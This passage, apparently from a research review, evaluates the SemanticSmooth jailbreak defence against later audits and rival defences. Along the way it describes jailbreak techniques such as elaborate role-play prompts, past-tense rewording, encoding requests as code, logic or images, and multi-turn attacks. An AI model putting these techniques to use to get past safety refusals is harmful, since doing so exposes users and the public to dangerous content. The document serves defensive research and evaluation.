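Ji and colleagues trained the policy on prompts from two attacks and one instruction set, InstructionFollow, that they also used in the evaluation, though they say the prompts themselves differ. For InstructionFollow, this is hard to reconcile with their numbers. They give 541 as both the size of the whole collection and the number of test instructions, which leaves none for the 50 training prompts. They may have written new ones or taken them from elsewhere.

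If the 50 prompts did come from the test set, they would make up about 9% of it, too few to account for much of the policy's lead on InstructionFollow. The policy also seems to work on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. It did not train on PromptRS, AlpacaEval or the two question-answering sets, yet on Vicuna it cuts PromptRS's success rate from 94.7% to 28.7% and loses less than three points on each of the three benchmarks.

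### One model as both voter and examiner

GPT-3.5 classifies the answers for the defence's vote, supplies the training signal for the policy, and scores whether each attack succeeded. If it misclassifies a certain kind of harmful answer as a refusal, the vote may return that answer to the user and the scoring may repeat the error, which would make the reported attack success rate too low. SmoothLLM uses the same kind of vote and could benefit in the same way, but Erase-and-Check and the other baselines don't vote on answers.

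The conference paper partly addresses this with a second score, in which GPT-4 rates how far each answer complies and how convincing and specific it is, from zero for a refusal to one for a full jailbreak. For PAIR on Vicuna, the average is 0.94 with no defence, 0.41 with SmoothLLM-Swap, 0.18 with the policy and 0.14 with Erase-and-Check. The order is the same as before, so the main result doesn't depend on GPT-3.5 evaluating its own votes.

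The two scores disagree for PAIR on Llama 2. GPT-4 gives the policy 0.10, better than LLMFilter at 0.18 and InContextDefense at 0.21, but the ranking by success rate is the reverse. This may be because a model answering a summarised prompt complies in vaguer terms, which GPT-4 marks down.

As a judge, GPT-3.5 also seems to miss some harmful answers. When the model under attack is GPT-3.5 with no defence, the GPT-3.5 judge classifies 15.3% of the DAN attempts as successful, while GPT-4's average score for DAN is 0.35. Even if every one of those successes scored the maximum of 1, they would add only about 0.15 to the average. The rest must come from answers that the GPT-3.5 judge classified as safe, unless the two tables are based on different runs.

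This kind of disagreement is common. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared judges across 49 models and found almost no agreement beyond chance between a phrase-matching rule and language-model judges (Cohen's kappa of 0.07 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). The language-model judges agreed only moderately with each other.

### What changed between the two versions

The helpfulness scores that appear in both versions are identical for Vicuna and Llama 2. Attack success rates on those models moved only a little when the team went from 50 harmful requests to 150. On Vicuna, for example, PAIR's success against the policy went from 20% to 22.0%. The GPT-3.5 figures changed much more:

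| Defence on GPT-3.5 | PAIR, 2024 | PAIR, 2025 | AlpacaEval, 2024 | AlpacaEval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 76.0 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| InContextDefense | 30 | 35.3 | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| Erase-and-Check | 12 | 4.0 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| SmoothLLM-Swap | 60 | 33.7 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| Policy-Ensemble | 28 | 6.7 | 90.3 | 87.3 |

In the preprint, Ji and colleagues reported that the policy lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.4 points and cut PAIR's success rate to about a third of its undefended level. In the conference version, the score drops by 7.5 points and PAIR's success rate falls to less than a tenth of its undefended level. The defence therefore looks much stronger on GPT-3.5 in the later test, but also more damaging to helpfulness.

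The comparison with other defenses also changes. In 2024, InContextDefense nearly matched the policy on GPT-3.5, with 30% on PAIR and 91.2% on AlpacaEval against the policy's 28% and 90.3%, and it needed only two examples in the prompt. In 2025, the policy does much better than InContextDefense on PAIR.

The extra harmful requests can't explain the new AlpacaEval scores, since that benchmark did not change. The scores might have changed because a different version of GPT-3.5 was used. The conference paper names the June and November 2023 releases in different places. The team doesn't explain the new figures.

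SmoothLLM also does worse on GPT-3.5 in the SemanticSmooth paper than in its own. It cuts PAIR's success rate by a factor of 2.3, whereas Robey and colleagues reported a factor of 29. The two papers used different sets of requests, and they agree on a factor of about two on Vicuna, so the gap may be due more to GPT-3.5's instability as a test model than to how the SemanticSmooth team ran SmoothLLM.

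Other groups have done little to check the helpfulness claim. *Breaking the Assumptions* tests semantic smoothing on newer models but does not measure how often the defended models refuse harmless prompts. Shen and colleagues did measure helpfulness with AlpacaEval and found that stronger defences generally lowered the score more, by up to 25% for some methods. They considered a single paraphrase a practical compromise. But their toolkit's version of SemanticSmooth has no learned policy, so they did not test the part that protects helpfulness in the original results.

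### Running time

Ji and colleagues timed each defence on Vicuna-13B, using Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. These are average seconds per prompt:

| Defence | One GPU | Four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Erase-and-Check | 4.38 | 0.54 |
| SmoothLLM-Swap | 7.76 | 0.62 |
| Policy-Ensemble | 51.38 | 3.41 |

On one GPU, the policy version of SemanticSmooth takes 72 times as long as the undefended model and almost seven times as long as SmoothLLM. Most of the extra time over SmoothLLM is spent rewriting the prompt. Choosing the transformations adds very little, since Uniform-Ensemble, which picks them at random, takes nearly as long at 50.24 seconds.

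The team argues that four GPUs make the defence fast enough for real-time use, with about three seconds of overhead. That is a fifteenfold speed-up over one GPU, but four GPUs working separately should give at most a fourfold speed-up, or about 13 seconds per prompt. The team doesn't explain the difference. They may have processed the copies in batches on four GPUs but one at a time on a single GPU. If so, much of the gain comes from batching and would be available on one GPU too.

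Real users might also wait longer than these figures, because the team timed only 50 GCG attack prompts. The defended model usually refuses these, and refusals tend to be short. A harmless request for an essay would need ten rewrites and ten full essays, nine of which the defence discards. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Shen and colleagues found that SmoothLLM-type defences used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and their toolkit's semantic version makes only three copies by default.

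## How it fared under harder tests and in later research

The results so far cover jailbreaks found on the undefended model. Ji and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which PAIR and PromptRS search for jailbreaks on the defended model itself. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Defence | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, Llama 2 | PAIR, GPT-3.5 | PromptRS, Vicuna | PromptRS, Llama 2 | PromptRS, GPT-3.5 |
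|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 19.3 | 57.3 | 94.0 | 32.7 | 85.3 |
| SmoothLLM-Swap | 48.7 | 6.0 | 39.3 | 37.3 | 15.3 | 24.0 |
| Erase-and-Check | 28.7 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Summarize alone | 41.3 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Uniform-Ensemble | 58.7 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 51.3 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| Policy-Ensemble | 36.0 | 2.7 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

On Vicuna, the learned policy cuts PAIR's success rate from 74.7% to 36.0% and PromptRS's from 94.0% to 22.7%. Ji and colleagues write that it "offers the best robustness against the PromptRS attack" on Vicuna and Llama 2, but Erase-and-Check does better on both, as it does in the table's other four columns. The mistake probably comes from the preprint, where the same sentence was about AutoDAN and was correct. In the preprint, the policy cut AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna from 90% to 42%, while Erase-and-Check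 cut it only to 60%. The gaps in the newer table are small, and Erase-and-Check reduces helpfulness far more on Vicuna and Llama 2, so the policy may still be the better choice for those models.

### How hard the adaptive attacks were

With no defence in place, a transfer attack and an adaptive attack are the same, so the top row should match the earlier transfer results, but PAIR succeeds on undefended Llama 2 only 19.3% of the time here, compared with 83.3% in the transfer test. The team doesn't explain the difference. As a result, the policy lets through 2.7% of PAIR attacks on Llama 2 in the adaptive test, which is supposed to be harder, and 27.3% in the transfer test. A real attacker can try both, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk.

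The team left out GCG because it needs gradients, which none of the defences can pass back to the attacker. This limits GCG as a search method, but a suffix found another way could still survive the rewriting. PromptRS, which optimises a suffix without gradients, still succeeds 22.7% of the time on Vicuna.

Running an existing attack unchanged is also a weak adaptive test. Ji and colleagues used the official code for both attacks and describe no changes aimed at SemanticSmooth. PAIR revises its prompts when the defended model refuses, but it gets no information that the defence will reword each prompt or that most of the ten copies have to succeed. Vicuna-13B, which wrote PAIR's prompts, is a poor substitute for a skilled attacker.

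Results from a rival team suggest that attacking the defended model directly makes PAIR little more effective against SemanticSmooth. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues found that it raised PAIR's success rate from 22% to 28% on Vicuna and from 14% to 16% on Qwen2.5, made no difference on Llama 2, and lowered the rate from 24% to 22% on GPT-3.5. More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

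### The 2026 audit with public jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy got past semantic smoothing without an adaptive attack. For *Breaking the Assumptions*, their August 2026 audit, they collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They tested these on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. For semantic smoothing, they used seven rewritten copies of each prompt. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

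| Model | Success with no defence | Success with semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all six | 13.33% | 16.00% |

Models defended by SemanticSmooth were jailbroken more often than undefended ones, by an average of 2.67 percentage points. This was the worst average result among the five defences the team tried on these prompts. SmoothLLM had the next worst, at 15.17%.

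The increase could easily be chance, so the audit doesn't establish that semantic smoothing makes models less safe. The team compared 600 baseline conversations with 1,200 that used semantic smoothing, but didn't report a significance test. A standard two-proportion test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.14 overall, 0.15 for Phi-4 and 0.28 for Granite.

This test is much stronger evidence that the defence failed to help. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite had room to improve. The team ran 200 conversations per model with smoothing, twice as many as in the baseline, and doesn't say why. Even if these were the same 100 prompts run twice, the 95% confidence interval rules out an average reduction of more than about two points on those two models.

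*Breaking the Assumptions* argues that a fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, including the role, the invented situation and the rules for answering, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. Before looking at the data, the team wrote down two predictions. Success rates would stay at or above the baseline, and the votes on each prompt would be lopsided, with nearly all copies refused or nearly all answered. The team reports that both predictions held.

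The lopsided votes limit how much extra copies can help. If nearly every rewrite of a prompt gets a harmful answer, the vote will come out the same with seventy copies as with seven.

### Why the audit and the original results differ

The audit probably didn't use the learned policy. Its background section describes the policy network, but its list of settings mentions only seven meaning-preserving copies, and the defences it tested can all be added to a stock model without fine-tuning. If it didn't use the policy, the fair comparison is with Uniform-Ensemble, which does much worse than the policy in the original paper.

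But the missing policy doesn't fully explain why the audit found no reduction in attack success. In the transfer tests by Ji and colleagues, even uniform sampling cut PAIR's success on Vicuna by half and that of the hand-written DAN prompts from 42.7% to 22.7%.

One likely reason is that the public jailbreaks are more elaborate. They average roughly 400 tokens, and the one printed in the paper combines an emergency, a cast of expert characters, a fixed answer format and a ban on warnings. The PAIR prompt that Ji and colleagues print is five sentences long. If a summary drops one device from a prompt that short, it may remove everything that disguised the harmful request, whereas a longer prompt would still have several devices left.

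The choice of prompts may also have made the defence look stronger in the original results. A transfer test uses attack prompts that have already worked on the undefended model. Chat models answer somewhat randomly, so some of those prompts worked by luck and would fail on a second try even without a defence. The public jailbreaks were not chosen for their success on these six models, so this effect was smaller for them.

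Newer models may also rewrite more faithfully. That should help with harmless prompts, since Ji and colleagues blame Llama 2's larger loss of helpfulness on poor rewriting. But a more faithful rewrite also keeps more of a jailbreak. Neither team tested this, though giving the same model a weaker and a stronger rewriter would be an easy check.

The audit also included attacks that spread a harmful goal over four turns of conversation. With a conversation monitor running, these attacks succeeded on all six models, at rates from 5% on OLMo to 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1. The team didn't test semantic smoothing against them. As published, SemanticSmooth rewrites a single prompt, and each turn of such an attack can look harmless.

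### Rewrites that weaken a refusal

*Breaking the Assumptions* suggests that a paraphrase may sometimes turn a request into one the model hasn't learned to refuse. VerbTense is the transformation most likely to do this. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that refusal training doesn't automatically carry over to past-tense requests, although models can learn to refuse them through further training on such examples. Shen and colleagues tested 49 models and found that past-tense rewording was among the most effective attacks, with an average success rate of 13%.

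VerbTense changes every prompt in much the same way. This may partly explain why it was the weakest of the seven transformations against GCG on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, though its light edits also leave more of the suffix in place.

The learned policy mostly uses VerbTense on prompts that look harmless, so the main danger is a harmful request in plain language with no jailbreak. The model would normally refuse it, but might answer the past-tense version. Ji and colleagues report results only for jailbreak prompts, so their results don't cover this case. An operator could leave VerbTense out, since SpellCheck also makes light edits and scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval for all three models.

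### Adding noise before the rewrite

In a May 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues argue that SemanticSmooth keeps models helpful but "frequently fails to reject harmful prompts". Their method, DR-Smoothing, first inserts, swaps, overwrites or deletes some characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of SemanticSmooth's seven transformations. These edits are meant to break the attack, and the transformation makes the text readable again for the model.

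The table compares the two methods, each with a learned policy. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the InstructionFollow score, all in percent. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Model and defence | PAIR, transfer | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo | InstructionFollow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 98 | – | 80 | 38.1 |
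| Vicuna, SemanticSmooth | 22 | 28 | 44 | 35.4 |
| Vicuna, DR-Smoothing | 20 | 22 | 38 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5, none | 32 | – | 60 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, SemanticSmooth | 14 | 16 | 46 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5, DR-Smoothing | 10 | 12 | 38 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3.5, none | 56 | – | 64 | 63.2 |
| GPT-3.5, SemanticSmooth | 24 | 22 | 38 | 58.7 |
| GPT-3.5, DR-Smoothing | 12 | 16 | 31 | 61.2 |

DR-Smoothing does better in every comparison, but often only slightly. All the PAIR figures are even numbers, which suggests the team used 50 requests. If so, the gap between 22% and 20% on Vicuna is a single prompt. Erase-and-Check still resists PAIR better than either method, with an adaptive success rate of 12% on Vicuna, but its InstructionFollow score there is only 19.3%.

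The SemanticSmooth rows are useful because they come from another group, which trained its own version of the policy. On Vicuna, that group found the same 22% success rate for PAIR transfer attacks as Ji and colleagues, and a similarly small loss on InstructionFollow. This is good support for the original claim, at least for PAIR and Vicuna. The defence did less well against AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5, where it reduced the attack's success rate only from 60% to 46%, so the policy doesn't fully solve the problem of richer fluent attacks.

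The "guaranteed" in the paper's title depends on $\alpha$, the chance that the model refuses a single altered copy, reaching about 0.89 for ten copies and 95% protection. To connect $\alpha$ to the share $q$ of the prompt that the noise changes, Lin and colleagues assume that

$$\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq,$$

and call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. It sets no minimum, so it can't show that more noise will ever make $\alpha$ large enough. The guarantee holds only if refusals really do rise this quickly with noise, and for fluent attacks that is the point in dispute.

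The paper also includes a version with two copies instead of ten, which cut running time from 7.7 to 1.6 seconds and raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 by at most half a percentage point. But GCG is the easiest of these attacks to break. The voting rule is also stricter with two copies, because a single refusal rejects the prompt. If a model wrongly refuses 10% of the copies of a harmless prompt, the two-copy version rejects that prompt 19% of the time. The team doesn't report helpfulness for this version.

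### Encoded requests and false alarms

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Summarize-only version of SemanticSmooth on two models that accept both text and images. It used eleven attacks that encode a harmful request in another form, such as formal logic, computer code or text inside a picture. The defense counted as failing on a request if any of the eleven attacks worked. This test is severe but realistic, since an attacker can keep trying.

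With five copies, the share of broken requests fell from 89% to 81% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 94% to 83% on InternVL3. With ten copies, the share on Qwen2.5-VL was 83%, and the difference from 81% could easily be due to chance.

Results varied widely between attacks. The success rate of attacks that wrapped the request in a programming task fell from 59% to 2% on Qwen2.5-VL, because a summary of a program no longer runs as a program. The rate for attacks in formal logic rose from 26% to 42%. Image attacks mostly still worked, since the defence rewrites only the text, not the picture. The rate for one image attack that hides the request among distracting items rose from 34% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vote itself causes some of these increases, because one of five differently worded attempts can succeed where a single attempt would fail.

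They also measured how often the defence refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the original paper did not. Qwen2.5-VL refused 24% of them with the Summarize-only version and 26% without the defence, so the defence did not measurably increase these refusals. The requests came from only two of the benchmark's ten topic categories, and the test doesn't show whether summarising made the answers worse.

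SemanticSmooth may be more useful when combined with other defences. Zhang and colleagues paired it with their own defence, which decodes a request before a safety classifier reads it. The combination reduced the share of requests for which a jailbreak succeeded to 30%, compared with 43% for the best setup without SemanticSmooth. But it also refused 84% of harmless requests, about the same as their own defence did alone, and they tested it with only one model and one classifier.

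### PandaGuard's favourable result

Shen and colleagues give the most positive outside assessment, crediting paraphrasing and semantic smoothing with "exceptional robustness" in their benchmark, built on the PandaGuard toolkit. They show each defence's results only in charts and give no success rate for semantic smoothing in the text.

The result is hard to apply to the published method. The toolkit's simplified version has no learned policy and may apply a single transformation throughout. The benchmark also used Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter for every protected model, whereas SemanticSmooth has each model rewrite its own prompts.

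If the benchmark ran Floyed's code, some of the measured robustness may come from the rewriter's refusals and not from smoothing. The separate rewriter, Llama-3.1-8B, has its own safety training and may refuse to rewrite a harmful prompt. Because of the slicing error in the code, the protected model might then receive only a full stop, and the benchmark would record a successful defence because the model had nothing harmful to answer.

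### Comparison with trained classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with trained classifiers that check prompts and answers. Its first paper on this method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, far less than SemanticSmooth adds with its 30 model calls per prompt.

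The next version uses less compute because it doesn't fully check every conversation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a small linear probe monitors every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, and a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, does the next stage of checking. The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The paper reports a compute overhead of 3.5%, but this is relative to the previous system, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 23.7%. In testing, nobody found one jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

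These figures are not directly comparable with SemanticSmooth's, because the refusal rates come from ordinary user traffic and eight target questions cover much less than the 150 harmful requests in the SemanticSmooth tests. Regardless of the benchmark, the classifiers have the advantage that users get the model's normal answer when a harmless prompt is let through, whereas SemanticSmooth answers a rewritten prompt even when it detects nothing wrong.

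SemanticSmooth is much easier for an outsider to set up than a linear probe. It works through an ordinary model API, and its policy was trained on only 150 prompts. A linear probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.
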